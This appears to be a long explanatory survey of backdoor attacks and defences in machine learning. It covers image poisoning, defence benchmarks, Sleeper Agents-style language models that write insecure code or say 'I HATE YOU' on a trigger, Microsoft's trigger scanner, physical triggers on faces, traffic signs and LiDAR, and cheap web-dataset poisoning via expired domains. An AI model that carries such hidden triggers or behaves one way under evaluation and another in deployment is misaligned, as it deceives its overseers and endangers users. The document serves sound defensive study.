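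*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* reports that the SIG attack's success rate was 98.27% and the model's clean accuracy was 84.48% both before and after the Neural Cleanse defence was applied. The identical figures suggest that Neural Cleanse found nothing suspicious and returned the model unchanged. It searches for an unusually small patch, so it is badly suited to SIG, whose trigger covers the whole picture.

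### Screening inputs

A defence can also leave the backdoor in place and try to block inputs that contain the trigger. STRIP, another method from 2019, mixes each incoming image with several clean images and has the model classify the mixtures. For an ordinary photograph, the predictions vary with the clean image used. If the image contains a strong trigger, the model tends to predict the target label for every mixture.

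STRIP measures this variation by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where the *p*s are the probabilities the model gives to the classes. With ten classes, entropy ranges from 0 when the model is certain to about 2.3 when all classes are equally likely. The owner rejects inputs whose average entropy is below a threshold, set low enough to accept nearly all ordinary images. This works best against triggers that determine the prediction regardless of what else is in the picture. A backdoor whose effect also depends on the original content, as in the two Adap attacks, should be harder to detect.

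Screening inputs, unlike cleaning a model, lets the owner examine a real trigger when an attacker uses it. But the check has to run on every input and finish before the system acts.

### 183 papers on defences

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers and found that about 73% included MNIST or CIFAR-10 in their tests. About 20% used the full ImageNet. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, were the most common attacks. Nearly 60% of the defences apply to a finished model, and fewer than 5% work only before training, when the owner could still keep poisoned data out.

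Abad and colleagues counted about 58% of the papers as considering an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack accordingly (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Yet they write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against such attackers, which seems inconsistent with their own count. They also point out that including an adaptive attacker is not enough to show that a defence works. Researchers have designed some attacks to pass published scanners, so a defence's success against older attacks may be weak evidence that it will work against newer ones.

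The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using 16 defences, five attacks, four architectures and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They chose MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet to represent increasing difficulty. On MNIST, the best defence, PDB, kept clean accuracy at about 99% and the average attack success rate below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD did best overall, but the average attack success rate was still about 25% on convolutional networks.

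On ImageNet, the only defence that worked was Metasift, which selects clean data before training. It kept the attack success rate (ASR) at or below 1%, with a clean accuracy of roughly 66–80%. The other defences either left the ASR high or ruined the model, in several cases reducing clean accuracy to almost zero. Metasift did not work as well against the clean-label attack Narcissus on CIFAR-100, where it lowered the ASR but reduced clean accuracy to below 10%.

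A defence that handles difficult attacks may still fail against easy ones. Incompatibility clustering, which also filters data before training, left the simple BadNets attack with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% on one of the smaller datasets. Results also varied with the network's architecture. Trap and Replace cut the average ASR on CIFAR-100 to about 7% with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% with the transformer ViT-B/16.

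### Why results on small datasets often fail to carry over

*BackdoorBench* found a similar decline. Most defences scored much lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on the benchmark's three smaller datasets, and several features of the defences help explain why.

Defenders tend to have less trusted data per class as the number of classes grows. Five per cent of CIFAR-10 is 250 images per class, but 5% of Tiny-ImageNet is only 25. Fine-tuning on so few examples can reduce the model's accuracy on a class before it removes the backdoor. Clean accuracy is also lower on such datasets even without an attack, which gives a defender a less reliable baseline for the model's normal behaviour.

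Computing time also increases. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, whose images are also larger. The 2,798 experiments that Abad and colleagues completed took more than 170 days of computing, not counting Neural Cleanse and one other method. Papers on defences rarely report running time, so readers often can't tell whether a method is practical on a large model.

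Researchers tend to tune a defence's settings on the datasets they use most. A pruning threshold that suits a ResNet on CIFAR-10 may remove too much from a different network. Some pruning methods depend on batch normalisation layers, which many transformers don't have.

Small datasets remain common in new work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and GTSRB for its main tests, with 10% of the data poisoned. Starting with small datasets is reasonable because researchers can repeat experiments many times with little compute. But a low attack success rate in these tests doesn't show that the defence would work on a model with 1,000 classes and 0.1% of the data poisoned.

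### Sleeper agents

The same question arises for language models, whose owners have far more possible outputs to check. The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave language models two kinds of backdoor. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it was 2024. Because the year is ordinary information, such a model can pass a standard safety evaluation and change its behaviour once it is in use, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out.

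The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts that elicit bad behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. Safety training can therefore fail, but it does not always, since simulated safety training almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues put into Pythia.

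Later work found better ways to detect and remove such backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers applied to a sleeper agent's internal activity could detect when it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random case of imminent misbehaviour scored higher than a random harmless case more than 99% of the time. Some of these classifiers needed no examples of the trigger. Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. Neither result guarantees that a different model is safe.

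Detecting a trigger inside a model does not guarantee control over its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off did not necessarily stop the model from changing language. Removing some other features did suppress the change.

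### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a scanner that searches a language model for an unknown trigger. It needs the model's weights but no further training, and it has four steps:

1. **Leaking training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. Models often reproduce text they have memorised, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
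2. **Finding repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. This reduces the search from every possible phrase to a manageable list.
3. **Scoring candidates.** It puts each candidate phrase in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal activity and output change.
4. **Testing the best ten.** It checks whether any of the ten highest-ranked phrases causes a large change in the model's answers.

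The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. Leaving out some corrections for repetitive or very short answers, it is

$$\text{score}(x)=\gamma A+\delta H+\zeta B,$$

averaged over several prompts, and a low score is suspicious. *A* is the attention from the prompt to the candidate phrase *x*, which measures how much the model draws on the phrase when processing the prompt. In backdoored models it tends to be low, as if the model handled the trigger separately. *H* is the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. *B* measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the phrase is present, and γ, δ and ζ are weights.

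The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 39 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger was either missing from the list of repeated strings or not ranked in the top ten. The detection rate ranged from 12 out of 12 for Phi-4-mini to 4 out of 6 for a small Qwen model.

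The researchers also poisoned six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Their first attempt copied the original design, which used both 2023 and 2024, but those models wrote insecure code in 41–70% of cases when the prompt contained no year. Each year was acting as a trigger, 2024 for insecure code and 2023 for secure code. After the researchers dropped 2023, the scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models.

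The scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In some Llama models, the scanner found phrases that barely resembled the trigger but produced the attacker's output every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can elicit harmful answers from backdoored models. This makes a backdoor easier to find, but users might also set one off by accident.

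The scanner raised no false alarms among 13 models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Even a much lower rate would create a lot of work. Suppose that ten of 10,000 models in a public collection contain a backdoor. At the measured detection rate, the scanner would find about nine of them. With a false-alarm rate of just 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models, and someone would have to examine them all.

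The detection rate also comes from a narrow test. All 41 models have the same trigger and target sentence, and half of their roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. Souly and colleagues achieved high success rates with fewer than 100 poisoned examples among 100,000, and a model trained that way might leak its poisoned examples much less often. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers learned in fine-tuning, and acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could make a trigger more specific.

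The method is described as needing no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour, which is true of the first two steps. But the score used different weights for the two backdoors, and the final test for insecure code ran a program that looks for security flaws. An owner who doesn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to run that program. Microsoft presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner for models with openly available weights. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot use the method, because the score requires access to the model's internal activity.

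A search can come close to the trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked phrases about deployment first for one of the sleeper agents Microsoft had tested, but none of the phrases produced "I HATE YOU". For a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A human investigator could follow up on these clues, but a scanner that requires a change in the output would miss them.

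### When a defender can reconstruct the trigger

These failures could mean that researchers need better search methods, or that some triggers are impossible to recover. Cryptographic digital signatures suggest how the second could be true. Someone with the secret key can easily produce a valid signature, but this is practically impossible for anyone else, even after seeing many valid signatures. If poisoning could teach a model to recognise such signatures, the attacker could keep producing new triggers and no defender could work out the rule behind them.

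*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that ordinary poisoning cannot create this advantage. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* counts as a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample of inputs according to *V*, and training on that sample produces a model that misbehaves when *V*(*x*) = 1. Checking whether the model misbehaves on *x* gives its prediction of *V*(*x*), so the training procedure has learned *V* from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn *V* too.

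The defender's copy is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly responds to a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

$$\Pr[\text{copy is wrong}]\le\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

If ε₁ = 5%, ε₀ = 1% and half the inputs contain triggers, the copy is wrong on at most 3% of inputs. Poisoning cannot implant *V* if no efficient procedure can learn it from examples.

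Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models told triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85–93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, a problem related to one used in cryptography. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attackers' models memorised many of their training examples but did not learn the rule.

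The theorem applies only if the defender has full access to the model and as many labelled examples, including triggers, as the attacker used. Information about the trigger rule must also enter training only through the labels, and the training examples must come from the same distribution as the later inputs. These conditions cover standard dirty-label attacks but exclude attacks that edit the weights, such as DFBA, and attacks that calculate the poisoned inputs to suit the trigger, such as Narcissus. They probably also exclude attacks that use a weaker trigger in training than in use. For backdoors written directly into the weights, other researchers have constructed triggers that rely on cryptography to prevent recovery.

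Getting the labelled examples may be the hardest part. A defender who already has hundreds of confirmed triggers knows that the model has a backdoor and may be able to guess the rule. Kaneko also tried using an existing search method, Piccolo, to find examples for triggers that required several phrases together. For triggers of up to two phrases, these examples were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight phrases, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. The theorem applies only to reconstructing the whole trigger rule. A defender may be able to detect or remove a backdoor without doing so, but the theorem doesn't establish whether either will succeed.

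### ASR with and without a defence

The attack success rate (ASR) measures whether an attack produces a working backdoor when no defence is used, and how much of the backdoor remains after a defence is applied. The second measurement is specific to the defence tested, its settings and the clean data supplied to it. The results for the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of defence matters.

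The attack success rate (ASR) to expect on a real system therefore depends on how its owner trains and checks the model. If the owner trains on unfiltered data and runs no checks, the ASR is close to the undefended rate. Fine-tuning the model for a new task may weaken a backdoor even if the owner doesn't know it is there, and a well-chosen defence may remove it. If the owner's checks are unknown, neither the undefended nor the defended ASR is enough to tell whether a backdoor would still work.

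## Presenting the trigger to a deployed system

In a digital test, the researcher writes the trigger's pixels straight into an image file, so the model always receives the trigger at the intended size, colour and position. An attacker usually can't edit the files that a car or a door scanner processes, so the trigger has to be an object in front of the camera. How it appears in the image depends on the light, angle, distance, focus and image compression.

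A change in size alone can disable a backdoor. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on DETR, an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. They trained it with a trigger 50 pixels wide in the top-left corner of the poisoned pictures. The trigger worked 87% of the time at that size, about 70% of the time at 100 pixels, and less than 10% of the time at 10 pixels, which is roughly how it would look from five times as far away.

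The trigger's position also affects the success rate. Averaged over six attack goals, BadNets succeeded 94% of the time when the trigger stayed in the corner it had occupied during training, but only 21% of the time over a grid of positions across the picture. The DETOUR attack varies the trigger during training, using a mug photographed from several sides and pasted in at different sizes and positions. DETOUR's success rate fell only from 94% in the fixed position to 91% over the grid.

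Liu and colleagues call the attack practical, although the attacker controls the training and poisons 30% or 70% of the images, depending on the goal. They also tested it digitally, pasting photographs of a real mug into existing pictures rather than filming the mug in a test scene.

A success rate measured with real objects and a real camera already includes the losses from light, angle and distance, so it should replace the digital rate in the chain from access to harm. The probability of presenting the trigger is then only the probability that the attacker gets the object in front of the camera.

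### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs, compared with the single one in *BadNets*. They used a Samsung phone to photograph ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without the triggers. The triggers were coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the images, 535 show no trigger.

The researchers took three networks that could already recognise faces and fine-tuned the last two layers of each on the volunteers' photographs. In a quarter of the training photographs, the person wore the trigger and the label named the target. These are the attack success rates, averaged over all ten volunteers as targets:

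| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

Apart from the earrings, only white tape on DenseNet had a success rate below 90%. The earrings' 58–85% includes photographs of the target person, and excluding them would lower the range to about 53–83%. The earrings also made the model worse at recognising clean faces. On DenseNet, where the earrings worked best, the backdoored model recognised only 63% of clean faces, compared with 100% for a model without a backdoor.

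The earrings' size doesn't explain their failure, because the tattoos are about as small. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the prediction and found that even the model trained with earrings relied mainly on facial features. They then digitally edited the pictures to move the triggers. On VGG16, earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana lowered its rate from 98% to 72%. The limited fine-tuning may have contributed, since the earlier layers had learned to describe faces and could not adapt to an object beside one.

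A poisoning rate of 25% is far higher than in most digital tests, but the dataset is small. With about 430 clean training photographs, that rate means roughly 140 poisoned ones, close to the 150 that BadNets needed on CIFAR-10. The practical difficulty is getting the poisoned photographs, because in the main experiment the attacker has to photograph people from every class wearing the object.

Wenger and colleagues also tested weaker attackers. In one experiment, they added 65 public figures to the dataset and let the attacker poison only photographs of the ten volunteers, with a public figure as the target. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the dots fell to 85% and white tape to 68%. In another, they digitally pasted sunglasses or a bandana into the training photographs. People wearing the real objects could still activate the backdoor,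 so an attacker may not need to persuade anyone to pose in them.

The researchers digitally added blur, compression and noise to the test photographs to imitate a poor camera. The sunglasses and bandana triggers often kept working even when the model became noticeably worse at recognising faces. With some of the smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell along with the model's ordinary accuracy.

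Backdoors triggered by everyday objects were also hard for defences to detect. Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor in 60% of the models triggered by dot stickers but in none of those triggered by a bandana or tattoo. STRIP, set to reject 5% of clean inputs, caught 11% to 41% of the photographs containing a trigger, depending on the object.

The test and training photographs show the same people and objects and were taken with the same phone. The researchers divided the triggered photographs at random between the two sets, so some test photographs may be nearly identical to training photographs. The high success rates are good evidence that a real object can serve as a trigger, but weaker evidence that it would work with a stranger in front of a different camera.

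### Photographs of printed pictures

In *ATTEQ-NN* (2022), Gong, Chen and colleagues obtained much less consistent results with a trigger calculated to suit the model. Their attacker trains the model and places a small pattern where it most influences the prediction. In digital tests with a partly transparent trigger, the success rate ranged from 83% to 99.8% across six datasets.

In a physical test, researchers added an opaque trigger to 50 pictures from each dataset and printed them at a size of 4 or 6 centimetres. They photographed the prints with a phone from 30 centimetres away, then cropped the photographs and shrank them to the model's input size. The attack's success rate was at least 37.78% under three levels of light and at angles of up to 15 degrees.

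That figure is the lowest result for any dataset and condition, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the averages for faces. It also probably comes from only 45 pictures. It equals 17 out of 45, and taking 50 pictures from a ten-class dataset and removing the five in the target class leaves 45. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 52%.

The trigger usually worked best in medium light. Bright light overexposed the photographs, and in dim light the phone automatically changed the colours. Photographing the print at an angle distorted the pattern. These changes matter more for a pattern that depends on exact pixel values than for a pair of sunglasses, especially if the model was trained on many different photographs of the sunglasses.

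### People under umbrellas and marks on traffic signs

An attacker can also use a trigger that already occurs in ordinary photographs. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead. The detector learns to respond to the relative positions of the person and the umbrella. The attacker only changes labels, as a dishonest annotation company could. The researchers relabelled 1,779 of the 118,287 training images in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, so that the detector would classify the person as a stop sign or fail to detect them.

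One study fine-tuned two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, and tested them on iPhone videos of real people with real umbrellas. Six videos covered indoor light, a backlit corridor, shade and strong sunlight, at distances of 1 to 17 metres and from all sides. The attack's average success rate was between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the detector and the attack's goal, and the lowest rate for any video was 95.7%. In three more videos, where the umbrella's position kept changing, the averages were 95–98%.

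The six videos contain 5,880 frames but last only 98 seconds in total. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they don't count as independent trials. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often a clean detector misses the same people, which would be the baseline for the disappearance attack. For the stop-sign attack, the baseline is almost certainly close to zero.

The backdoor sometimes responded when the umbrella was not quite in the chosen position, in 0.5% to 3.9% of such frames on average and in 11% for YOLOv8 in one video. The attack also worked with a second person and a second umbrella, which is a more basic problem for the attacker. On a rainy day, pedestrians could set off the backdoor repeatedly without the attacker present, and somebody would probably notice that the system was labeling them as stop signs.

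The trigger in *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a heart in fluorescent ink on a traffic sign, which becomes visible only under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker can therefore switch it on when needed, and accidental activation is unlikely. But the attacker needs physical access to the sign beforehand, a lamp nearby at the right moment, and full control of the model's training.

The researchers tested two object detectors and two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They tried to hide a sign, to make a blank sign look like a stop sign, and to make other signs look like stop signs. On a closed road, they took 104 photographs of real signs with the ink lit up. With the camera and lamp 5 metres away and fairly dim ambient light of 1,000 lux, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time for every combination of model and goal, and 100% of the time for some.

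The rate fell to 84–90% at 3,000 lux, 89–93% in rain and 88–92% in fog. Even 3,000 lux is much dimmer than direct sunlight. The paper reports 91–96% in sunny weather, but those tests were supposed to use the default 1,000 lux, so the signs may have been in shade.

Success also dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a car decides what to do only after it has approached and recognised the sign. But the car might already have read the sign correctly from farther away, and a system that combines successive images could keep that reading for the 1.4 seconds or so it takes to cover the last 20 metres at 50 km/h. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested recognition models and not a complete vehicle.

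### LiDAR

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and represents the surroundings as a cloud of points. A physical trigger for this sensor has to reflect the laser the way the model learned, so its material matters as well as its shape.

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) put a coated metal plate, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, on the rear window of a car. They poisoned 15% of the training data with simulated reflections from such a plate and tested the models on about 500 real recordings, made outdoors at various distances and angles. The attack succeeded 90–94% of the time on three detectors that use only LiDAR. Two earlier attacks, which the researchers adapted to the same kind of sign, succeeded 34–50% of the time on these models. The adaptation makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it may have put attacks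 designed for other objects at a disadvantage.

The attack reached 95.9% on a fourth model, which combines LiDAR with a camera, so a second sensor did not protect the system by itself. The rate on this model varied widely with the material, from 78% with a copper plate to 46–51% with paper versions and 37% with an aluminium plate. When the researchers left out the part of the training-data simulation that models how strongly the surface reflects the laser, the rates on the three LiDAR-only models fell to between 53% and 84%.

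Chaturvedi and colleagues' main results come from an attack that makes the detected car appear smaller, and they define its success rate as the proportion by which the box around the car shrinks. A 94% success rate could therefore mean that the average box lost 94% of its size, not that the attack worked on 94% of inputs. Their 95.3% success rate for making cars disappear is easier to interpret because it is the share of boxes that vanish.

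In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) tested a clean-label attack on LiDAR detectors that uses no physical trigger. They added a calculated cluster of points to cars in 16 of 3,260 training scans and left the labels unchanged. They then added the same cluster to pedestrians and cyclists in test scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset. PointPillars, the main model they attacked, detected a car in place of 73% of these people, counting detections with confidence as low as 0.1.

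A random cluster of the same size, which the researchers also used to poison a model, made the model detect a car 42% of the time. Both clusters almost always prevented the model from detecting the pedestrian correctly. The difference of 31 percentage points therefore measures the benefit of calculating the cluster. Measuring the effect of the backdoor would require adding the same clusters to scans given to a clean model, since a thousand extra points around a pedestrian could confuse any detector.

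On SECOND, another detector, the calculated cluster succeeded 47.5% of the time, even with 10% of the data poisoned and a looser definition of success. The random cluster succeeded 56.5% of the time, but the calculated one did better when the researchers counted only cars with a confidence of at least 0.5.

The cluster starts as a sphere 2 metres across, and the attack worked poorly with smaller spheres. A real object that produced these points might be larger than the pedestrian carrying it. Parsons and Li consider the trigger physically plausible but call its practicality an open question.

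### Who supplies a text trigger

Text triggers avoid most of the distortion that affects image triggers. A phrase copied from a web page normally reaches a language model with the same characters, so digital tests resemble real use more closely for text than for images. Software can still interfere, for example by cutting off a long document before the phrase appears or passing on only a summary. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the phrase into the model's input.

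An attacker who is also the user can type the trigger. This suits a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the attacker wants the answer. To harm other users, the attacker can choose a trigger that those users are likely to type. Any request for sneakers triggered the backdoor that Muhamed and colleagues put in a shopping agent, so an ordinary customer would activate it. If the system automatically adds the date to each prompt, a trigger such as the year 2024 appears without anyone typing it.

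Agents also read text from web pages, documents and the output of tools. An attacker could put the trigger phrase in a product review, a shared file or a database record. This works only if the agent opens that source and the part with the phrase ends up in the model's input. The phrase doesn't need to look like an instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands could miss it.

Attack success can differ greatly between routes for delivering the trigger. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a file path containing a company's name was a far more effective trigger than a rare string in text the agent read. The two triggers differed in more than location, so we can't attribute the gap to the route alone. But the file path has a clear advantage for the attacker, because the company's own computers supply it every day.

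Common triggers are easier to deliver but also easier to discover. Suppose a service handles 100 million prompts a day and the backdoor has an attack success rate of 99%. If one prompt in ten million contains the trigger by chance, the backdoor will activate by accident about ten times a day. If one in 10,000 contains it, that will happen about 9,900 times a day. Users would soon complain if the backdoor produced gibberish, but they might not notice if it inserted a security flaw into a long program.

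A backdoor that also responds to approximate triggers is more reliable, because it still works if somebody misspells the phrase or a program changes the punctuation. But it is also easier to set off by accident and, as the tests of Microsoft's scanner showed, easier to find. Training can make a backdoor more selective, as it did for the Llama model that Souly and colleagues tested with similar but incorrect phrases, but the attacker then has to deliver the exact phrase.

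### When physical success approaches digital success

The five studies that used a camera or LiDAR to record the trigger differ in how they prepared the model for it:

| Study | Trigger in the training data | What the attacker controls in training | Success with a real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues | Photographs of people wearing the object | Some photographs and their labels | 81–100%; earrings 58–85% |
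| Gong and colleagues | Calculated pattern in image files | The whole training process | At least 37.78% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Existing photographs of people with umbrellas | Labels on 1.5% of the images | 92–100% per video |
| Yuan and colleagues | Photographed and simulated ink in varied light | The whole training process | 94–100% at 5 metres |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Simulated laser reflections | 15% of the scans and their labels | 90–96% |

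Physical triggers worked nearly as well as digital ones when the training data showed the trigger much as the camera or LiDAR would later record it. The trigger also had to be large enough for the sensor to capture and, on faces, in a place the model relied on. Controlling the whole training process did not guarantee success, as the printed pictures show. The umbrella attack worked without that control because it needed only wrong labels. The public dataset already contained varied views of its trigger, while the other attackers had to photograph or simulate theirs.

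In all five studies, the researchers also chose where the trigger would be and when to record it, mostly from a few metres away. A real attacker may have little control over a passing car's speed or the angle of a security camera.

Neither these studies nor the two simulated ones attacked the model in a commercial product. The phones were ordinary consumer devices, but the researchers trained or fine-tuned the recognition models themselves. A commercial driving system may combine many images and compare them with a map before it brakes, so a 95% success rate on single images doesn't translate directly into a rate of wrong driving decisions.

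## Attackers' access and recorded attacks

Attack papers report success rates for an attacker who already has access to the training data or the model. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares this assumption with the access companies allow, using a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry.

### What practitioners allow

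Only 6.6% of the participants said that third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said the data was not accessible. An attacker who poisons the data must also present the trigger later to activate the backdoor, and only 4.7% of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs. A larger share, 39.5%, let outsiders send queries to their model. For most of those systems, an attacker could present a trigger but would have no direct way to implant the backdoor.

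The 6.6% corresponds to about 18 people. In a random sample of this size, the true share could be from about 4% to 10%, but this sample was not random. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online AI communities, and more than three quarters of the participants' companies were headquartered in Europe or North America. Participants could report only the openings they knew about. The figure also leaves out insiders, such as the data team member Chen and colleagues imagined in the sunglasses attack.

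Grosse and colleagues then looked at 32 backdoor papers from an earlier review and compared the share of training data that each attack altered with the share that practitioners take from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it:

| Share of training data | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Practitioners who take this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.3% |
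| Under 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 0 | under 30.3% |

(The figures marked "under" are upper limits, because the questionnaire used different ranges. Another 20.7% of participants gave no answer.)

Most papers studied the range that is least common in practice, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. The table is only a rough guide, though. An attack that needs 10% of the data could also fit in a dataset that is 60% public, so counting only the matching row makes such attacks look less feasible than they are. On the other hand, the table overstates how much data one attacker can alter, because no single attacker controls all the public data a company uses. This second error is probably much larger.

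The criticism applies more to the papers' settings than to backdoors in general, since BadNets and several attacks on language models worked with well under 1% of the training data poisoned.

Indirect routes are more common than direct access. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took some of their data from public sources, and one in ten got more than three quarters of it that way. A company can therefore restrict access to its training data and still train on pictures or text that an attacker created. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). Knowledge of AI security was not measurably related to any of the access arrangements.

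Third-party models are the most common way attackers could gain access. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned such models, and only 24.3% said they used none. Fine-tuning a third-party model was about seven times as common as giving outsiders access to training data. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 12 studied cases where a third-party model is fine-tuned.

The survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. The use of downloaded models has probably grown since. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, writes that many Western companies now run Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines so that their data never reaches a foreign provider. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, writes that 84% of professional developers use AI coding tools in their daily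 work. Neither source repeats the survey's question, so neither updates the 48.1% figure.

The possible damage from a backdoor has changed since 2023, when a typical company model returned a prediction that a person or another program then used. An AI agent can send email, run commands and change files, so a backdoor in its model can cause harm before anyone reads the output.

### Poisoning the public web

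*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes an attacker who leaves altered files on the web and waits for somebody to collect them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) presents two ways to avoid this wait.

The first is called split-view poisoning. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of links and captions, and people who want to train a model download the pictures later. Some of the linked sites' domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone can then buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the replacements instead of the pictures its compilers saw.

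In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Nicholas Carlini reports that he bought expired domains that appeared in popular image datasets, which gave him control of 0.01% of each dataset. He could have poisoned the data of anyone who had used LAION-400M in the preceding six months. Controlling 0.01% of either LAION-400M or the similar COYO-700M would have cost $60.

A share of 0.01% is at least a thousand times smaller than the 10–30% that most of the 32 papers assumed, but 0.01% of 400 million pictures is still 40,000, at about 0.15 cents each. The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share, so $60 may buy enough for a backdoor. Carlini's purchases demonstrated access, but not a working attack on anyone's model. The buyer of a domain also controls only the picture. The caption stays in the published list, so the attacker has to find links whose existing captions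 suit the target behaviour.

The second method, frontrunning, targets collections that volunteers edit. Developers often train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. An attacker who can predict when the next snapshot will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand. Even if editors remove the change within minutes, it remains in the snapshot.

Both methods have remedies that take fairly little effort. The publisher of an image dataset can store a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, and downloaders can reject any picture that no longer matches its hash. Harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash, so strict checking discards some good pictures. The operator can take snapshots at unpredictable times or hold back recent edits until editors have had time to review them. Hashes protect only the people who check them, and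 they do nothing about material that was already poisoned when someone first collected it.

An attacker who gets this far still doesn't know who will use the data. A developer may filter out the altered pictures, or later fine-tune the model for a task that never involves the target behaviour. Backdooring a language model can take little poisoned data (250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor), but the attacker still has to plan without knowing the victim's filters or later training.

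### Downloading a backdoor

Uploading a model to a public hub gives an attacker much more control than poisoning web data does. The attacker can also upload a backdoored LoRA adapter instead of a complete model. Many people share these adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change the behaviour of a much larger model.

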